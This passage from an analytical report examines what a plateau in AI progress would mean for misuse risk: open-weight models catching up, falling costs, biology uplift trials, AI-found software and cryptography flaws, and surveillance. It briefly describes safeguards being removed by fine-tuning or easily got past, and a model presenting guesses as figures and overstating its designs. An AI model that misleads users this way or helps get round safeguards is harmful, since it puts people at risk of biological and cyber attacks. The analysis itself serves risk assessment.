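Defenders would also lose the benefit of having better models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could partly make up for this by running more copies, since they own more chips. That should help with searching software for flaws, but it might not help against a new toxin, because even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that an attacker designed with a weaker model.

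Once one developer publishes an AI model, nobody else has to train it. The basic model leaves this out because it assumes that people use only the AI models they train themselves.

### A lead of a few months

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score. On 3 December the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

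Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability are mostly a little longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. It scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, while the best closed models had reached 171 by October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

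Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and a model from DeepSeek. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The American testing office, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability but only four in hacking. The estimates differ on which gap is larger, but they all fall between about three and seven months.

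If the leading models stopped improving and open-weight developers improved as fast as closed models had been improving, they would catch up within four months in general ability and six or seven in hacking. They would need longer if the leading companies had stronger private models, or if whatever stopped the leaders also slowed everyone behind them. But even at a tenth of the pace, they would close a gap of six and a half months in about five and a half years. They could also train their own models on the answers of the better models that already exist.

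Some of these developers might stop publishing their models. For example, a company that had caught up might prefer to charge for its model, or a treaty might forbid publication. But only one developer needs to release a model, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

The most useful safeguards work only on closed models. A company that controls access can watch for misuse, ban users, fix broken safeguards, or withdraw the model. As AISI explains, it loses these options permanently when the weights become public. Developers can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2's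 safeguards allowed help with developing attacks on software.

While AI advances, safeguards on closed models protect people from each new ability roughly until open models catch up. In a plateau, that protection would run out within months or a few years, and nothing would replace it. Safeguards on closed models would then stop only people who didn't know of an equally good open model or couldn't run one. Government checks on closed models would also lose much of their value. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

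### How far costs would fall

Even if every developer kept its weights secret, training a model as good as today's best would become cheaper. Suppose it costs $500 million now, the International AI Safety Report's figure for a leading training run. By the estimates used earlier for the overhang, chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third. Together they divide the cost each year by

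1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5

The table shows what happens if some of these gains stop. "Half the pace" means that algorithms become 1.73 times as efficient each year, so a threefold gain, which now takes one year, would take two.

| What keeps improving | Cost after two years | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | $25 million | $280,000 |
| Chips, and algorithms at half the pace | $75 million | $4.4 million |
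| Only chips | $225 million | $68 million |

In the top row, a small company could afford a model like today's best in five years, while in the bottom row only governments and rich firms still could. Which is more realistic depends on why progress stopped. If models had hit a ceiling like the one for recognizing handwritten digits, researchers could still find ways to reach it with less compute. If researchers had run out of ideas, the top row is hard to believe. An algorithm that gives the same result with a third of the compute would usually give a better result with the original amount, so efficiency can't keep tripling for long without the best models improving too. If ideas had run out, the remaining gains would come mostly from chips, and those gains would also slow if AI companies bought fewer chips.

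Smaller developers could still benefit from methods that the leaders had already invented, including some that are secret now but would leak as employees changed jobs. But Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the Transformer helped most at large scale, so a developer with few chips may gain less than the average estimate suggests.

People who can download a model pay only to run it, and that cost can fall much faster. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a comparable model released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. For another pair, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12. Prices include profit margins, so part of the difference may come from switching from an expensive seller to a cheap one, a saving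 buyers can make only once.

Better chips would continue to reduce running costs during a plateau. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that chips can improve much more at running models than their raw speed suggests. Reaching a given level of capability also takes less hardware over time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an August 2025 analysis found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Progress was rapid then, though, and developers might find it harder to shrink the best models if they had few new ideas.

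### Getting more from the same model

Lowering the cost of running a model can make it more capable, because many models do better when they can work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study that measured hacking ability by task length, much as METR does for software work. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. If the price per token fell to a fifth, an attacker could do the longer tasks for what the shorter ones used to cost.

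Extra training can also improve an existing model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from the later stages of training. Once weights are public, anyone with the skill and the chips can try this. If extra training kept adding important new abilities, the leaders could use it too, and the frontier would still be advancing. But followers could spend years applying methods that the leaders had already exhausted.

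A plateau limits growth in the capability of the best systems more than it limits growth in what a typical user can do with them. Defenders would have to prepare for the most anyone might get out of the published models, which may be well above what those models do at release.

### Using the time before everyone has it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability away from the public indefinitely. Rules for the most advanced models at any given time apply to a few very large developers, but rules for a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, have to cover more people each year as costs fall. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains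 a little uranium.

She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability at the frontier and its wide availability. Developers can lengthen it by keeping their newest models closed for a while, and researchers can by forecasting dangers earlier. Governments and companies would use this time to build defences, many of which don't involve AI.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos is a real example. Starting in April 2026, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in publicly reported flaws after Mythos, which suggests that defenders were working through the backlog. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 gave everyone else similar abilities. Z.ai gave defenders slightly more time by holding back the weights for two weeks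 while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Five months was enough to find many flaws, but a fix protects users only once it reaches their machines. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so a slow update can itself be dangerous.

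Abilities that existed when a plateau began would still spread on roughly the timetable above, so a plateau wouldn't lengthen the buffer defenders have against them. But no stronger models would arrive to create new dangers, so defenders who weren't ready when the buffer ended could keep working without falling further behind. Toner's main doubt about her own strategy is that AI may advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A plateau would remove much of this doubt.

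### Adapting to a fixed target

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. If a group wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, police could cooperate across borders to catch its members (avoidance), the grid operator could find and repair flaws in its software (defence), and hospitals could install backup power (remedy).

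To choose such measures, people repeatedly identify a risk, look for responses, put the best ones into practice, and check whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues think the speed of AI progress makes this especially difficult. In a plateau, a city could test its defences, correct what failed, and test them again against attackers with much the same tools.

Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to follow the pattern of pedestrian collisions and smoking in Britain, which both rose and then fell. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. But Bernardi and colleagues also point out that countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Cigarettes hardly changed in that time, so a hazard that stays the same doesn't guarantee a quick response.

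### How high the hazard rises

The hazard from misuse could follow the same curve, rising as access spreads and falling as people build defences. In a simple model, it depends on how many would-be attackers have the capability and how many of society's weaknesses remain:

hazard after *t* years = *M* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*a*)) × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

*M* is the yearly hazard if every would-be attacker had the capability and nobody had improved any defences. Half of the attackers who still lack the capability get it every *a* years, and defenders remove half of the remaining weaknesses every *d* years. The last column gives the chance that a catastrophe ever happens if *M* is 0.2 per cent a year. All the numbers are invented.

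| *a* (spread) | *d* (defence) | Hazard peaks after | Peak, as a share of *M* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.0 years | 25% | 0.14% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 2.6 years | 58% | 1.2% |
| 3 years | 5 years | 4.2 years | 35% | 0.9% |
| 1 year | 20 years | 4.4 years | 82% | 5.3% |

Faster defence helps more than slower spread in most of these cases. Starting from the second row, slowing the spread by a factor of three reduces total risk by a quarter, while speeding up defenders by the same factor reduces it by three quarters. A slower spread mainly postpones the danger, which helps only to the extent that defenders make progress in the meantime. For the same reason, a six-month delay before the spread begins lowers total risk by about 7 per cent if *d* is five years, but by 29 per cent if *d* is one year.

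The model assumes that defenders eventually remove every weakness. If a tenth of these were impossible to remove, the hazard would settle at a tenth of *M* and continue as a state risk for as long as the plateau lasted.

Software probably benefits most from a fixed level of capability. Before releasing its code, a company can check it with the same model that attackers have and fix the flaws it finds, which leaves attackers less to discover. The company has to spend about as much on the search as they do, because spending more uncovers more flaws. Old equipment is a bigger problem. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. A plateau would limit how much stronger the gang's AI could become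 before the hospital finished its repairs, though it wouldn't speed up those repairs.

Biological defences may take longer. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease more closely. She stresses that she isn't a specialist, and she doesn't estimate how long these measures would take. Screening could make an attack harder fairly soon if most suppliers took part. A vaccine protects people only after somebody has developed it, made enough of it and persuaded them to take it.

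The target would also be less fixed in biology, where a model that never improved could still help somebody more in 2035 than today if laboratory equipment had become cheaper and easier to use. Some of the relevant AI tools also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A plateau at the frontier might hardly slow the development or spread of such specialised tools.

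Toner limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of more powerful tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility of an AI that nobody can control. Careful companies might refuse to deploy it, but as costs fell, somebody less careful could eventually build one. If capabilities plateaued at a level where such an AI could be built, the spread of that capability would keep adding to the risk of losing control, however quickly people patched software or developed vaccines.

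## Evidence on catastrophic misuse of existing systems

The model of spread and defence used an invented hazard of 0.2 per cent a year for a world where every would-be attacker had today's best AI and nobody had improved any defences. If capabilities never rose again, the real number would largely determine how dangerous the plateau was, and researchers have begun to measure parts of it. Much of this work is in biology, where researchers test for uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they could use.

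### Novices in a laboratory and at a desk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly chose 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time, without safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

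Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

There were signs of a modest benefit, though. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI didn't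 turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does little to rule out a smaller benefit.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in work done entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. Experts had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with AI outscored them on three of those four. The experts had worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

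Both results can be right, and one of Zhang's tests suggests why. In that test, everyone received the scientific paper containing the key information, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Mistakes in running the test make it weaker evidence than the others, but it fits what happened in the laboratory. Active Site's participants had eight weeks to find the right papers and watch demonstrations, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AI probably saved its users a lot of searching, which would explain why they got further through the steps but didn't finish more often. It couldn't give them manual skill, and novices often can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

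Neither trial could have detected a very small effect, which might still matter. Suppose a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 people with relevant training, and the same tiny share of each group would release a pathogen if they could. Raising the novices' chance of success from zero to 1 in 100,000 would add as much risk as raising the trained people's chance from 1 to 2 per cent. Detecting the change among novices would require a trial with hundreds of thousands of them.

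### People with some training

The second change may be more likely. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts could also use AI to work in a neighbouring field, while those already in the relevant field would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with slightly more background in biology benefited more, but nearly all of them were beginners, so the trial is a weak test of this idea.

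Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.1, describes an exercise that comes closer. Five teams, each pairing biologists with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those two scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and one of the other teams scored highest for innovation. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small and had no comparison group, and nobody had to carry out the plans in a laboratory.

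The known cases of worrying use also involve trained people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, as Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report*. That description is broad, since much ordinary research on disease also has military uses, and it doesn't establish that any of the scientists wanted a weapon. Anthropic also sees only its own users, and it chose the most notable cases.

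### How far the trials lag behind

Both trials used models from 2025. On a set of virology questions, Zhang's novices scored 0.28 with AI and the experts scored 0.22. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scores 0.58 on its own on a slightly updated version of the test. *ABC-Bench* (2026) finds that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and software.

*ABC-Bench* also reports that an older model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. If poor hands-on skill stops most novices, better and cheaper robots could raise the hazard during a plateau even if no AI model improved. The robots would first have to reach people who shouldn't have them, and governments and suppliers could try to prevent that.

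Newer trials don't yet settle the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of whether the company's new model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, with a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The results were not statistically significant, the trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to decide whether releasing it adds risk. But the hazard during a plateau is the total from all models, which could remain high even if each developer in turn found that its own model added almost nothing.

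Developers' own assessments are more current. Anthropic cautiously assumes, because it can't be sure, that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Biologists who probed the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. They also found it presenting guesses as figures and overstating what its designs could do, and less knowledgeable users often carried such errors forward.

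An earlier Anthropic post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, went further, saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The company believes that its filters, access controls and security make the remaining risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible". That judgement depends on the safeguards working. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. In Zhang's trial, about nine in ten participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards of 2025. In a plateau, open-weight models would catch up and make such filters much less useful.

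Outsiders can check little of this. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, expand its trials with human participants, and commission independent assessments. A company might understate its model's dangers to sell it or overstate them to make it look impressive, so it's hard to know whether to adjust the figures up or down.

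Independent evidence arrives late, according to a co-author of the Active Site trial writing for METR. A team of four spent over a year on the trial, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The co-author recommends a large trial about every six months, and separate studies of whether AI helps teams of experts. A plateau would make it much easier to keep the evidence current, since a careful study of the best models would still describe the best models when it was finished.

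### From a trial to a yearly risk

Estimating a hazard rate from laboratory skills requires guessing how many people would try, whether they could get what they needed, and what would happen next. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the Active Site results were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, had the least accurate median forecast, at 40 per cent.

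The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent before they saw the trial's result and 0.2 per cent afterwards. They also gave estimates for imagined repeats of the trial with newer models. The last two columns below extend their forecasts on the assumption that the yearly chance stays the same, as it might in a plateau if defences didn't improve.

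| Trial result | Chance of such an outbreak in 2028 | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual result from 2025 | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
| 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% | 13% | 30% |
| 50% succeed | 1.3% | 23% | 48% |

These figures include laboratory accidents and attacks by people who never used AI, so AI accounts for only part of the risk. The forecasters still put the risk at 0.3 per cent when they imagined only 5 per cent succeeding, so in the second row AI would be responsible for about 0.4 percentage points a year. Their estimates also varied widely. Before they saw the result, the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

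It is unknown which row applies to the models of late 2026. The median forecast was that only 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, which would leave the risk close to the first row. But the same forecasters had just greatly overestimated how much AI would help, and they may have overcorrected. If Anthropic's cautious assumption is right, one of the lower rows could be more accurate.

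### Shared software and cryptography

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

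AI most clearly helped defence in this case, by helping honest researchers find the flaws first. If criminals had found them first, they could have attacked a large part of the web before anyone knew what to fix. Even so, the known harm was disruption, and a much worse attack would have led to stolen data and huge costs, still far short of mass death.

A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates, could be harder to repair, because many systems rely on the same few methods and replacing one can take years. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency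 asked both companies to pause this research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

A plateau would not make these weaknesses disappear. A model as good as the one that found them could presumably find them again, so the companies' secrecy gives time to replace the affected methods but not permanent safety. It also prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are. Here too, the response has so far been defensive, as the people who found the problem told the government and limited who could see it.

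Existing models could be used for more attacks than they have been. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release. The rating describes what the model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses it and how quickly defenders respond.

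Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) accept in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the most severe cyber risks might never arrive if AI progress stalled. But they think it would be risky to plan on this, because the AI of early 2026 was already straining existing defences. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so criminals attacked either a few valuable targets or many targets in the same crude way. AI makes tailored attacks cheap enough to be profitable even if they rarely succeed. If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $1,000, an attacker makes money as long as more than one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

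Zhuo and colleagues' position paper argues that defences are under strain but doesn't measure how much. The PHP episode provides some of the missing evidence, since large organisations restricted their own sites because they doubted they could install a fix in time. But the paper describes a criminal who wants as much money as possible from as many victims as possible. That criminal has little reason to destroy a power grid, and needs the victims' banks to keep working. The argument therefore supports a forecast of widespread and expensive crime much better than one of millions of deaths. To kill millions, an attacker would probably have to keep electricity, water or hospitals out of action over a large area for weeks while engineers failed to restore them by hand, which a government at war might try to do.

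### Damage that builds up slowly

Scarce labour used to limit surveillance too. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and still could not read everything. Existing language models can read and summarise more messages than any police force could, and they will get cheaper to run. Surveillance is also among the seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's September report, so the danger isn't purely theoretical. A company can ban users who do this, but a ban doesn't affect a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

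A government could pose an existential risk if it used AI to make its rule permanent and worldwide. Surveillance helps a government find dissidents and disloyal officials, two common threats to its rule. It helps less when the economy fails, the leader dies or a rival country wins a war. If AI plateaued at today's level, a ruler would also still need many soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. So present AI might well prolong a dictatorship by decades, but it is much harder to see how it could keep one in power forever.

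Kasirzadeh, whose account of accumulating risks Vredenburgh drew on, describes how manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights could reinforce one another until institutions were too weak to survive a shock.

A risk like this would be easy to miss early in a plateau. Suppose the yearly chance of collapse is 0.01 per cent today and grows by 5 per cent a year as the damage accumulates. Over the first 20 years, the total risk is about 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if the yearly chance stayed constant. Over a century, it is about 23 per cent, compared with 1 per cent. The initial chance and the growth rate are both invented, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the growth continues.

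Kasirzadeh gives a plausible mechanism for collapse, but nobody has shown that collapse is becoming more likely, or that AI is the reason. A long plateau would give people more time to repair the damage, with systems they had come to understand, but they could also become more dependent on those systems. Researchers could at least watch for the intermediate steps, such as hospitals becoming unable to work when their software fails, or courts and newspapers losing the ability to establish what happened.

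### Serious, catastrophic and existential harm

An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would fall well short of the millions that count as a catastrophe here, so Parry's forecasts can't be used directly as estimates of catastrophic risk. If one in ten of the outbreaks they describe killed millions, the median forecast of 0.2 per cent a year would imply a catastrophic risk of 0.02 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent over fifty years. If one in a hundred of those catastrophes led to extinction or permanent collapse, the existential risk over fifty years would be about 0.01 per cent. Both fractions are guesses, and different ones could change the results a hundredfold.

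The evidence is thinner for catastrophic harm than for serious harm. For serious harm, it consists of real events, such as the fraud, hacking and surveillance that Anthropic disrupted and the websites that restricted access in October. For catastrophic harm, it consists of tests and expert judgement, and is strongest in biology, because a pathogen can spread far beyond its point of release. There is a reasonable case that existing AI could contribute to millions of deaths, but the evidence does not yet support a confident estimate of how likely that is.

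There is almost no direct evidence about existential harm from today's systems. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and societies recovered. An engineered pandemic could be far deadlier, but to end humanity's prospects it would have to reach nearly everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. Known diseases have all left survivors, so a pandemic that did this would probably require a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's finding that its model can't replace the experts needed to make one is therefore mildly reassuring. But it is also the finding most easily overturned by one more advance in AI, or by a team that already has those experts.
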